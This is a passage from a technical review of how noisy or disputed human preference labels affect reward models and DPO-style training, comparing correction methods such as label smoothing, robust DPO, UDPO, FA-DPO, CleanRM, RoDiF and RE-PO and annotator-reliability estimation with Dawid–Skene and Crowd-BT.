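Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: random flips, draws from the Bradley–Terry formula, and random errors added to each answer's score. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm, and the paper concludes that only the rate matters. That conclusion is too broad, because in all three the better answer still gets more than half the labels on every pair, until the labels become pure chance. The experiment didn't include annotators who are usually wrong about one type of answer, the case where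 the kind of noise should matter most.

Two common safeguards against overfitting didn't help. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally didn't reduce the damage and sometimes made results worse. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, significantly lowered performance.

### A third of the labels contradict the better score

Aouad and colleagues used a much larger set of labels. They made 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts and scored every answer with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. In the noisy version of the experiment, they drew each label at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels favoured the lower-scoring answer.

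They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. To imitate a trained policy, they generated many answers to each new prompt and kept the one that the small model scored highest. Choosing from more answers helps at first but can eventually favour answers that the small model scores too highly, so the researchers recorded the best true score reached at any number of answers.

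That best score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of labels, whether or not the labels were noisy. For the smallest reward model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. The curve therefore keeps its shape under noise, but noise could still lower the scores, because a curve half as high could fit just as well. The researchers suggest that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

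The curve's slow rise may explain why a large dataset could tolerate noise. Cutting 300,000 labels to 100,000 would lose only about 15% of the improvement gained since the first 600. If 20% random flips make labels about a third as useful, as they do for close pairs, they should cause a similar loss. This is only a rough estimate, because flips also distort the spacing and losing labels doesn't.

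The 33.6% noise is also unusually mild. Luo and colleagues treat a label sampled from a Bradley–Terry model as clean, so by their convention this dataset has no noise. The contrary labels fall mostly on close pairs, where the worse answer is only slightly worse. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can average out random variation in the labels, not what happens when a third of them are mistakes.

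### When people contradict the programmed reward

In these experiments the researchers decided what counted as correct. The human labels for the two robot-hand tasks in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* are harder to interpret. They contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one task and 55% in the other. The paper calls them exceptionally noisy and says their quality is the main limit on its method in these tasks.

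The trained policies' scores make these contradiction rates hard to accept. On the task with 60% contradictions, the paper's method scored 70.2 and an earlier method, DPPO, scored 76.3. On the task with 55%, the paper's method scored 89.0 and DPPO scored 75.1. The scores are measured with the same programmed reward that the labels supposedly contradict. If 60% of the labels had been random flips, 1 − 2ε would be −0.2, and the policies should have learned to do the task badly.

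The paper also randomly flipped labels for a simulated four-legged robot. Both methods it tested, its own and DPPO, performed worse as the flip rate approached 50%. The robot hand did well at a supposedly higher rate, so its labels are probably not noisy in the same way.

One explanation is that people were judging something sensible that the programmed reward doesn't capture. For example, a person might prefer a clip that ends with the hand holding the object correctly, while the total programmed reward is higher for a clip that stays fairly close to that position throughout. Labels like these could contradict the programmed reward on most short clips and still lead to a policy that completes the task.

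The labels may also have mattered very little. These policies were trained offline, on a fixed set of recordings, and the paper's method was partly trained to imitate those recordings. Offline training can produce good behaviour even from a wrong reward, an effect known as the "survival instinct". For this reason, the paper avoided a popular collection of recordings in its main tests, but the two robot-hand datasets belong to that collection. However, a third method, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.4 on the same tasks, so good recordings don't guarantee a good score. The paper attributes LiRE's low scores to its need for repeated segments.

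The results are good evidence against random mistakes, but they don't show which of these two explanations is right. Training on shuffled labels would help distinguish them. If the scores stayed the same, the policies had learned little from the original labels. If the scores fell, people's judgments contained useful information that had been treated as error because it disagreed with the programmed reward.

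The Atari experiments show more clearly how an annotator's aims can differ from what the program learns to do. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the program became passive. Treating these labels as mistakes would hide the fact that the annotator was trying to teach good play and the reward model learned a poor substitute for it. The poor results in *Montezuma's Revenge* therefore came partly from mistakes and partly from the difference between the annotator's goal and the game's score.

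### Why some systems tolerate more noise

The same noise rate can describe very different data. If a third of labels are flipped at random, about a third will be wrong even when one answer is far better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, only 5% are wrong when the two answers' scores differ by 3, but 45% are wrong when they differ by 0.2. The rate also depends on which pairs the researchers choose. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same formula gave 20–25% contrary labels for summaries and 25–30% for conversations, because more of the conversation pairs had close scores from the reward model.

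How harmful noise looks also depends on what researchers measure. A win rate counts a slightly better answer the same as a much better one, so it can stay high while the spacing between scores gets worse. A robot depends on that spacing when it weighs a small gain in speed against a rare crash. The fit of a curve, as in the work of Aouad and colleagues, is an even weaker guide to the size of the loss.

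The same label noise can hurt performance more on some tasks than on others, even with the same method. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, with 2,000 comparisons for each robot, a simulated two-legged walker's performance barely dropped until 20% of its labels were flipped, while a four-legged robot's declined more steadily. Some tasks may have many policies that score well, so a slightly wrong reward still leads to one of them.

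The effect of noisy labels also depends on whether people keep labelling while the policy learns. Ibarz and colleagues saw the true game score fall temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. The annotator then received new clips of that behaviour and could correct the reward model by labelling them. When the researchers stopped updating the reward model and trained a new policy on it, performance collapsed in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, because the policy kept exploiting the same errors.

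## Correcting the training loss for flipped labels

Random flips shrink score gaps predictably, so a developer who knows the flip rate ε can change the training loss to compensate. The algebra is short, but the correction is harder to apply because nobody knows ε for a real dataset, ε probably differs from pair to pair, and a dissenting opinion looks the same as a flip.

### Label smoothing

Let w be the answer that the label records as preferred and l the other one. L(w, l) is the ordinary loss, −log σ(gap), with w taken as preferred, and L(l, w) is the loss with the label reversed. Label smoothing trains on a mixture of the two:

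(1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w).

Label smoothing applied to DPO is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. With ε = 0.2, each label counts as 80% of a vote for the recorded choice and 20% of a vote against it. The loss on a single label is then lowest at a gap of 1.39, where the model gives the recorded choice an 80% chance of winning. The ordinary loss has no such minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens. Smoothing therefore limits the damage when a large model memorises a flipped label.

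Label smoothing doesn't undo the flips. If the true reward gap between two responses is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped, an ordinary reward model learns a gap of 0.57. With label smoothing at the correct ε of 0.2, it learns 0.34, because smoothing has the same average effect on the loss as flipping another 20% of the labels.

### A loss that is right on average

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss whose average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. Suppose the loss is x when the record favours A and y when it favours B. If the annotator really chose A, the record favours A with probability 1 − ε, so x and y must satisfy

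(1 − ε)x + εy = L(A, B).

If the annotator really chose B, the same reasoning gives

εx + (1 − ε)y = L(B, A).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes y. The result is the loss for robust DPO, or rDPO:

x = ((1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A)) / (1 − 2ε).

Label smoothing adds a share of the loss for the reversed label, and robust DPO subtracts it. Suppose the annotator chose A, the model scores A higher than B by 1, and ε is 0.2. The clean loss is 0.313.

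| Loss | Label recorded correctly (80%) | Label flipped (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Label smoothing | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| Robust DPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

Robust DPO penalises the model even more than usual for contradicting a flipped label, but it compensates on the correct ones.

This only works on average, and the average becomes harder to estimate as ε rises. The two possible losses for a pair differ by the gap divided by 1 − 2ε, so their variance is

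ε(1 − ε) × gap² / (1 − 2ε)².

At a gap of 1, the variance is 0.44 when ε is 0.2, 6 when ε is 0.4, and about 625 when ε is 0.49. When ε is one half, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and leaves the best policy unchanged. But it also shrinks the useful part of the loss, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. They proved, for a simplified type of policy, that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data. This is the same increase as for close pairs without a correction.

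The loss also has no lower bound. As a model fits a recorded choice more strongly, L(w, l) approaches zero while the subtracted L(l, w) keeps growing. If each pair has only one label, a large enough model can keep lowering its loss by memorising every label, including the flipped ones.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct preferences, and the researchers reversed 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, the classifier gave robust DPO's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as for training on clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, and cDPO, which uses label smoothing, scored 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the corrected loss scored 0.94, label smoothing 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78. Label smoothing therefore did worse than the ordinary loss in DPO but better with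 a separate reward model. The task suited the corrected loss because the flips were random and the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores.

They also trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers (HH) without adding any flips. Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers improved on the starting model's by 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. Robust DPO's gain over DPO is much smaller than one might expect from 40% injected noise, but it comes from real labels.

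### Putting the flips into the prediction

Another approach keeps the form of the loss and uses the flip formula to change the model's prediction. If p is the model's probability that the recorded choice wins without flips, the loss is

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

Ibarz and colleagues used a version of this for Atari. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrived at the same correction by another route. Their loss is

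−log((e^gap + a) / (e^gap + 1)), where a = ε/(1 − ε).

This formula differs from the previous one only by a constant, so it trains the same model. It is called URM when it trains a reward model and UDPO when it trains a policy directly.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the changed-prediction loss biased, and Wang and colleagues call theirs unbiased. Both are right, because they use "biased" in different senses. The loss is biased in that it doesn't equal the clean loss on average, but unbiased in that, with enough labels and the correct ε, the model that minimises it is the correct one. Minimising the robust DPO loss also gives the correct model under these conditions.

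The two corrections treat surprising labels very differently. Suppose the model already puts A ahead of B by 3 and ε is 0.2. The table shows how strongly one more label pushes the gap towards the answer it names.

| Loss | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 0.04 | 0.12 |

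Under Wang and colleagues' loss, labels that strongly contradict the model have little effect. This helps when those labels are flipped, but if the model started out confidently wrong, correct labels also have little effect.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on HH and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries, with the original labels and with up to 40% of them flipped. They included IPO, which uses a squared loss to aim for a fixed gap and doesn't correct for flips, and Dr.DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which weights each pair to limit the influence of unreliable ones. The figures below are for Llama-3.2-3B and show how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

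| Method | HH, as collected | HH, 40% reversed | TL;DR, as collected | TL;DR, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

UDPO does much better than DPO but only slightly better than the other robust methods, and Dr.DPO beats it on TL;DR. On the original TL;DR labels, IPO, which does not model flipping, improved on DPO by 14 points, as much as UDPO did. This makes it harder to credit the gains on natural data to undoing flips. DPO may have been overfitting, which several different losses would reduce.

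The reward-model version had a smaller effect on the original labels. For the same language model, it raised the TL;DR win rate from 79.4% to 82.8% on those labels and from 69.1% to 77.5% when 40% of them were reversed.

### Guessing the flip rate

Developers usually choose ε by trying several values. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on HH and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Those labels contain flips too, but if the flips are random, the better model still scores higher. At a flip rate of 20%, a model that matches 90% of clean labels will match 74% of the noisy ones, and a model that matches 80% will match 68%. If the errors follow a pattern, however, this test favours a model that has learned the pattern.

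High accuracy also doesn't show that ε is correct, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the true flip rate is 0.1. With unlimited labels, both robust DPO and UDPO would learn the following gaps.

| Assumed ε | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 |
| 0.3 | 3.23 |
| 0.35 | grows without limit |

A is ahead in every row, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change. But once the assumed flip rate exceeds the share of contrary labels, here about 32%, the correction turns a modest preference into a certainty. For a robot that has to weigh risks, this could be as dangerous as not correcting for flipped labels.

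Wang and colleagues did prove that overestimating ε is harmless with their loss, but their proof assumes that the true preference is certain, meaning that without flips everyone would always choose the same answer. The correct gap is then infinite, so overestimating ε can't make the learned gap too large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose a slightly worse answer fairly often, so the guarantee fails. Wang and colleagues' advice to set ε high enough to cover any likely noise is therefore safer for pairs with a clear right answer than for matters of taste.

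With robust DPO, overestimating the flip rate ε harms training even when the true preference is certain, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. Wang and colleagues say that a bad choice of ε can make robust DPO or label smoothing perform worse than the ordinary loss.

### A flip rate for each pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers than on short, clear ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore predict a separate flip rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the same changed-prediction loss but replaces the fixed ε with

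ε(pair) = σ(weighted sum of the pair's features).

The features are the answers' lengths, how predictable they are under the language model, and their implied rewards under the current policy. For each feature, the method uses the two answers' average and their absolute difference. Neither changes if the answers are swapped, so the flip rate doesn't depend on which answer is labeled as preferred.

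When the predicted flip rate is below one half, a label pushes the policy in the recorded direction, but more weakly than in DPO. At one half the label has no effect, and above one half it pushes the policy the other way. FA-DPO can therefore learn from pairs that annotators usually get wrong, which a method with a single flip rate ε below one half can't do.

The policy and the flip rates have to be learned together. Xu and colleagues first train the policy for a while, then hold it fixed and fit the flip model to the labels that are unlikely under the policy. Next they hold the flip rates fixed and update the policy. They keep alternating, for example with 20 batches for the flip model and 50 for the policy.

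The starting point matters because two opposite explanations fit the labels equally well. Replacing every p with 1 − p and every ε with 1 − ε leaves the predicted labels unchanged. For example, people might prefer A and rarely mislabel, or prefer B and nearly always mislabel. Early training has to steer the policy toward the correct explanation. In tests with 20% of the labels flipped, the flip model's accuracy was between 97% and 99% with this early training and between 77% and 85% without it. The paper's proofs don't cover this problem because one assumes that the flip rates are already correct and the other assumes that the policy is.

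In the main tests, Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, UltraFeedback and a cleaned version of HH. With 40% reversed, a small model called Pythia-1B had these results:

| Method | Accuracy, cleaned HH | Win rate, cleaned HH | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |
| cDPO | 60.9% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 67.1% |
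| rDPO | 56.8% | 54.1% | 47.7% | 57.8% |
| FA-DPO | 98.8% | 78.6% | 70.8% | 69.8% |

FA-DPO also improved a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on UltraFeedback, raising accuracy from 65.0% to 78.9% and the win rate from 56.1% to 68.5%.

These results are impressive, but the test favoured FA-DPO. The researchers chose which labels to reverse using the same type of formula that FA-DPO learns, and they reversed every pair above a cut-off. Once the method has identified the pairs an annotator always gets wrong, it can easily correct them, but real mistakes are less regular. On the unaltered labels, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO. On the cleaned HH data, the win rate rose from 87.0% to 88.7%.

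Flip rates can also differ between annotators. Cao and colleagues object to treating all labels as equally reliable. The next section covers methods that estimate each annotator's reliability.

### Starting from a few clean labels

A small set of trusted labels can help separate real preferences from flipped ones. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to estimate flip rates for individual answers. The method covers ratings of single answers, such as likes and dislikes, but doesn't yet cover comparisons between answers.

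Each answer has two flip rates: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad rating, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. A small neural network predicts both. The method then turns each recorded rating r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a corrected rating:

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

For example, if μ is 10% and ν is 30%, a recorded "good" becomes 1.17 and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.5. Neither value is a possible rating, but the averages are correct. A truly good answer gets 1.17 nine times in ten and −0.5 otherwise, which averages to 1, while a truly bad answer averages to 0.

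The network learns the flip rates by comparing the corrected ratings with the clean ones. It uses optimal transport, which finds the matching between two sets of points with the smallest total distance. Two answers are farther apart if their texts differ in meaning or their ratings disagree, so the matching tends to pair similar answers. If the network underestimates how often people rate a certain kind of bad answer as good, the corrected ratings for those answers will be too high, which puts them farther from clean examples with similar texts. Training adjusts the flip rates to reduce the total distance.

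Pan and colleagues then train the reward model with a version of the robust DPO loss that allows for two flip rates. They tested it on three datasets, keeping 5% of the ratings clean and flipping some of the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test ratings that the model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

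| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with the changed-prediction loss | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| Full CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate rates accounted for much of the improvement. The lead over TrainRef, which also uses the clean ratings, was smaller. The better reward model also produced safer policies. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 without correction.

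The comparison between the two kinds of loss conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results. CleanRM did better with the loss that is right on average, but UDPO, which changes the prediction, usually did better than robust DPO. The experiments used different kinds of labels and models, so neither loss is a safe default.

### Limiting the influence of gross errors

If only a few labels are badly wrong, a developer can treat them as outliers without estimating anyone's flip rate. One approach, which Xu and colleagues contrast with their own, assumes that errors are sparse and fits them along with the reward. A simple version gives each pair its own adjustment to the score gap and adds a penalty of λ to the loss for each unit of adjustment, so most pairs need none. When a label strongly contradicts the model, adjusting the gap adds less to the total loss than changing the scores would, and the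 label's push on the scores never exceeds λ. With λ = 0.5, a flipped label on a pair with a gap of 3 has a push of 0.5 instead of 0.95.

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) limits the influence of wrong labels in robot training. The robots use diffusion policies, which start with a random action and refine it over several steps. Each label counts as a vote for every policy that agrees with it. If one of three labels is wrong, the right policy gets only two votes, and a method that requires agreement with all three labels will reject it. RoDiF instead keeps any policy with at least a share 1 − γ of the votes, where γ is the largest share of wrong labels the developer expects.

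Counting whole votes would give training no gradient to follow, so Vatsa and colleagues use the smooth function σ for each vote. The size of each label's gradient is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the policy's probability for the recorded choice. The gradient is small when the policy strongly agrees or disagrees with the label. At a gap of 3 against the label, it is 0.05 before multiplying by a factor that all labels share.

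The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks in which a robot arm could succeed in more than one way, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The labels favoured one way, and the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of them. The table shows how often the robot behaved in the preferred way.

| Task | Before training | Clean labels | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 84% |
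| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 41% |

With 30% of the labels reversed on the obstacle task, the best of three rival methods reached 71%. RoDiF lost very little from the flips on that task but about 10 points on stacking. The labels came from pairing every preferred run with every other run, so each run appeared in many pairs and most of its labels stayed correct. People who label separate pairs wouldn't provide that much repetition.

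The method makes no assumption about which labels are wrong, but it needs a reasonable γ. On the obstacle task with 20% of labels reversed, it worked best when γ matched or slightly exceeded the true rate. With γ at 0.8, it ignored too many good labels. For two of the tasks, the researchers set γ from the amount of noise they had added, which a developer with real labels couldn't do.

PORT, a method by Zhu and colleagues, reduces the influence of individual words or parts of words instead of whole pairs, since a bad answer can contain good passages. It gives less weight where the model assigns the rejected answer's text an unexpectedly high probability compared with the chosen answer's. With 30% of the labels reversed on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 67.6% with PORT, 62.1% with robust DPO, 60.5% with cDPO and 56.8% with DPO. Label smoothing helped here,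 although it had hurt DPO in the film-review experiment.

Their analysis also explains why reducing a label's influence can backfire. Early in training, the model can't tell good answers from bad, so a surprising label is probably correct. For random flips, their proof guarantees an improvement only when the flip rate exceeds the average chance the model gives to the truly worse answer. At a flip rate of 30%, the guarantee holds only if the model gives the better answers more than a 70% chance on average.

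None of these methods addresses low-quality text that has an accurate label. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* tested the effect of such text separately by adding low-quality reviews to the starting model's training data and leaving the preference data unchanged. The resulting policy earned less reward until it had moved far from its starting point.

### Dissent treated as error

The main objection to all these corrections is that they can remove legitimate disagreement. Suppose again that 30% of people prefer B and nobody makes a mistake. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% will train the model to predict that only 17% prefer B, about the same reduction as a majority vote of five annotators. At an assumed rate of 30%, the model will learn to predict that nobody prefers B. Measuring accuracy on held-out labels won't reveal the problem, because A is the more popular answer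 with or without the correction.

This is a practical danger, because researchers often count disagreement as noise. Wang et al. rely on Gao et al.'s noise range of 20–40%. Liang et al. define noise to include ambiguous preferences, and Vatsa et al. list annotator disagreement as a kind of corruption. CleanRM's example of noise is a choice between a practical answer and an empathetic one. The paper calls both appropriate, but treats a preference for empathy as a departure from the "true preference" for practical help.

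The best reply comes from Xu and colleagues, who divide labelling into two stages. A person first forms a preference, which can be uncertain. Then something outside that preference, such as distraction or tampering, may reverse the label. Only this reversal counts as a flip, so a correction should not alter labels that reflect honest differences in preference.

The definition is sound, but the labels show only the combined result of both stages. FA-DPO has to separate the stages using features such as length, and length is also one of the main things people disagree about. If a minority prefers short answers, FA-DPO could learn that labels on pairs of very different lengths are often flipped, and discount that minority's choices.

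Clean labels could distinguish annotators' mistakes from their real preferences if developers collected them by asking the same annotators to reconsider their choices. The annotators would correct their mistakes and keep the choices they meant. CleanRM's experiments instead used the datasets' original ratings as the clean labels, so any mistakes in those ratings counted as correct.

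## Estimating who is reliable and weighting their labels

A model with a single flip rate weights a careful annotator's labels the same as a careless one's. If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate each annotator's reliability and give the more reliable ones more weight. Most preference labels have no answer key, so the developer has to estimate reliability from how often annotators agree with one another, or with a model trained on everyone's labels.

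### When one vote should beat two

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first picks answer A and the other two pick B. If A is better, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, A is better with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the majority is probably wrong.

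A majority vote of these three people would be right 79% of the time. A developer would do better to use only the first annotator's labels.

The same calculation gives every vote a weight of log(r / (1 − r)), where r is the annotator's reliability. The weight is 2.2 for the first annotator and 0.41 for each of the others, so it would take six annotators like them to outvote the first. The weight is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who is usually wrong.

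### Reliability without an answer key

The standard method comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimated how often each person made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true entries.

In the example, agreement rates alone are enough to recover all three reliabilities. If two annotators have reliabilities r and s, their agreement rate satisfies

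2 × agreement − 1 = (2r − 1)(2s − 1).

The first annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand side is then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three pairings. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2r − 1)² = 0.64 for the first annotator, so that annotator is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The other two are each right 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. Both solutions fit the agreement rates exactly, and we can choose the first only by assuming that people are usually better than chance.

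Dawid and Skene's model also covers questions with more than two possible answers. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true answer. The matrix can distinguish an annotator who calls too many ties from one who picks at random.

They fitted the model with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the answers and each annotator's reliability. Suppose the three annotators judge 1,000 pairs. All three agree on 340, the first is outvoted on 180, and each of the others is outvoted on 240.

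1. Take the majority's choice as a first guess at the latent preference. The first annotator matches it 82% of the time and the others 76%.
2. Use these reliabilities to calculate the probability of each answer on every pair. When the first annotator is outvoted, they now have a 31% chance of being right.
3. Re-estimate each annotator's reliability as the average probability that their labels are right. This gives 78% for the first and 70% for the others.
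4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Estimates | First annotator | Each of the others | Chance the first is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the majority vote | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| After one round | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| After five rounds | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| After several hundred rounds | 90% | 60% | 80% |

Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure". It is especially slow here because people who label almost at random provide little evidence about anyone else's reliability.

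Simpler ways of rewarding agreement can work much less well than Dawid and Skene's method. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, a 2026 paper on sorting products for price statistics, found that method six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote in tests on simulated annotators. A rule that raised annotators' weights whenever they matched the consensus was barely more accurate than the vote, because experts and mediocre annotators both eventually reached the maximum weight.

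### Linking different comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to label the same item, but preference datasets often have only one label per pair. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, solved part of this problem by combining reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, estimates a score for every item and a reliability r for every annotator from

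P(annotator picks A) = r × σ(gap) + (1 − r) × σ(−gap).

This is the flip formula with a separate flip rate, 1 − r, for each person. The scores connect labels on different pairs. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, an annotator who prefers C to A looks less reliable, even if nobody else compared A and C.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. The passages came from documents that already had a reading grade from 1 to 12. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 67.0% for one fitted to majority votes. The gain was small, probably because most annotators were good. In a simulation where annotators were right two-thirds of the time on average, the improvement was larger, from 80.0% to 86.9%.

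Yamagata and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in 2021. In their small Pac-Man game, eight simulated trainers were right between 20% and 90% of the time, and each commented on about a fifth of the moves. The program used EM to estimate each trainer's reliability while it learned to play. The estimates approached the true values, and the program learned faster than one without trainers.

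The game also gave this program points, so it could check a trainer's advice against what happened next, which a chatbot's developer usually can't do. A trainer who disagreed with all the others could still get a high reliability estimate if their advice led to better scores. Yamagata and colleagues point out that a low estimate may be due to a fault in the programmed reward rather than in the trainer, so developers should investigate before replacing a trainer.

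### RE-PO checks each label against the model

RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, estimates reliability while training a language model. The model's own preferences take the place of the other annotators' votes. Let p be the probability the model gives to the recorded choice, and r the annotator's estimated reliability. The chance that the label is correct is

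w = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

For an annotator with r = 0.9, w is 0.9 when the model gives the recorded choice a 50% chance, 0.5 at 10%, and 0.16 at 2%. RE-PO then trains the model with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its reverse. This resembles label smoothing with a different amount of smoothing for each label. Next, RE-PO moves the annotator's estimated reliability, r, a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the current batch, and repeats the cycle.

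Cao and colleagues say that a very low w reverses a label, but this happens only when r is below one half. When r is above one half, w is always larger than p, so the label still pushes the model towards the recorded choice. At p = 0.02 and r = 0.9, the push is 0.14, compared with 0.98 in ordinary DPO.

Two language models were trained and tested on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges their answers against a reference model's. The table gives win rates adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

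| Training data | Model | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback prompts | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | not tested | not tested | 31.8% |
| MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | not tested | not tested | 41.1% |

RE-PO also improved results with three other training losses on the UltraFeedback prompts, although label smoothing beat it in two of the six comparisons. The seven-point gain for Mistral-7B probably overstates the method's benefit, because it depends on starting every reliability estimate at 0.9. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was only 30.9% to 31.4%.

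The UltraFeedback results can't show whether RE-PO ranks annotators correctly, because that data doesn't record who gave each label and Cao and colleagues treated all of it as the work of one annotator. MultiPref does identify its 227 annotators, and the gains there are good evidence that RE-PO helps on real human labels. But on that dataset they compared RE-PO only with ordinary DPO, not with a version that gives every annotator the same reliability, so we can't tell how much the separate estimates contributed.

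Cao and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's preferences are already perfectly calibrated, but a developer with such a model wouldn't need the labels. They also acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. However, in a test with random errors added to known labels, the estimates stayed close to the true values with an ordinary small model.

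Some of the labels RE-PO rejected were plainly bad. One prompt asked for only a topic number. The answer labeled as better gave the right number but added a long series of invented problems, some with wrong answers, while the other gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

### Estimating reliability before training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which chooses a label for each pair before training. It applies Dawid and Skene's model to three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It keeps the most probable label for each pair and discards pairs for which that label is a tie. An annotator's reliability is their average accuracy across the three kinds of pair.

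RGPO also gives less weight to pairs that annotators disagree on. It ignores votes for a tie, weights the others by reliability, and calculates an agreement score s, which is 1 when everyone picks the same answer and 0 when the weighted votes split evenly. It then multiplies the pair's training loss by (tanh(s) + 1)/2. This adjustment is mild. With equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.5.

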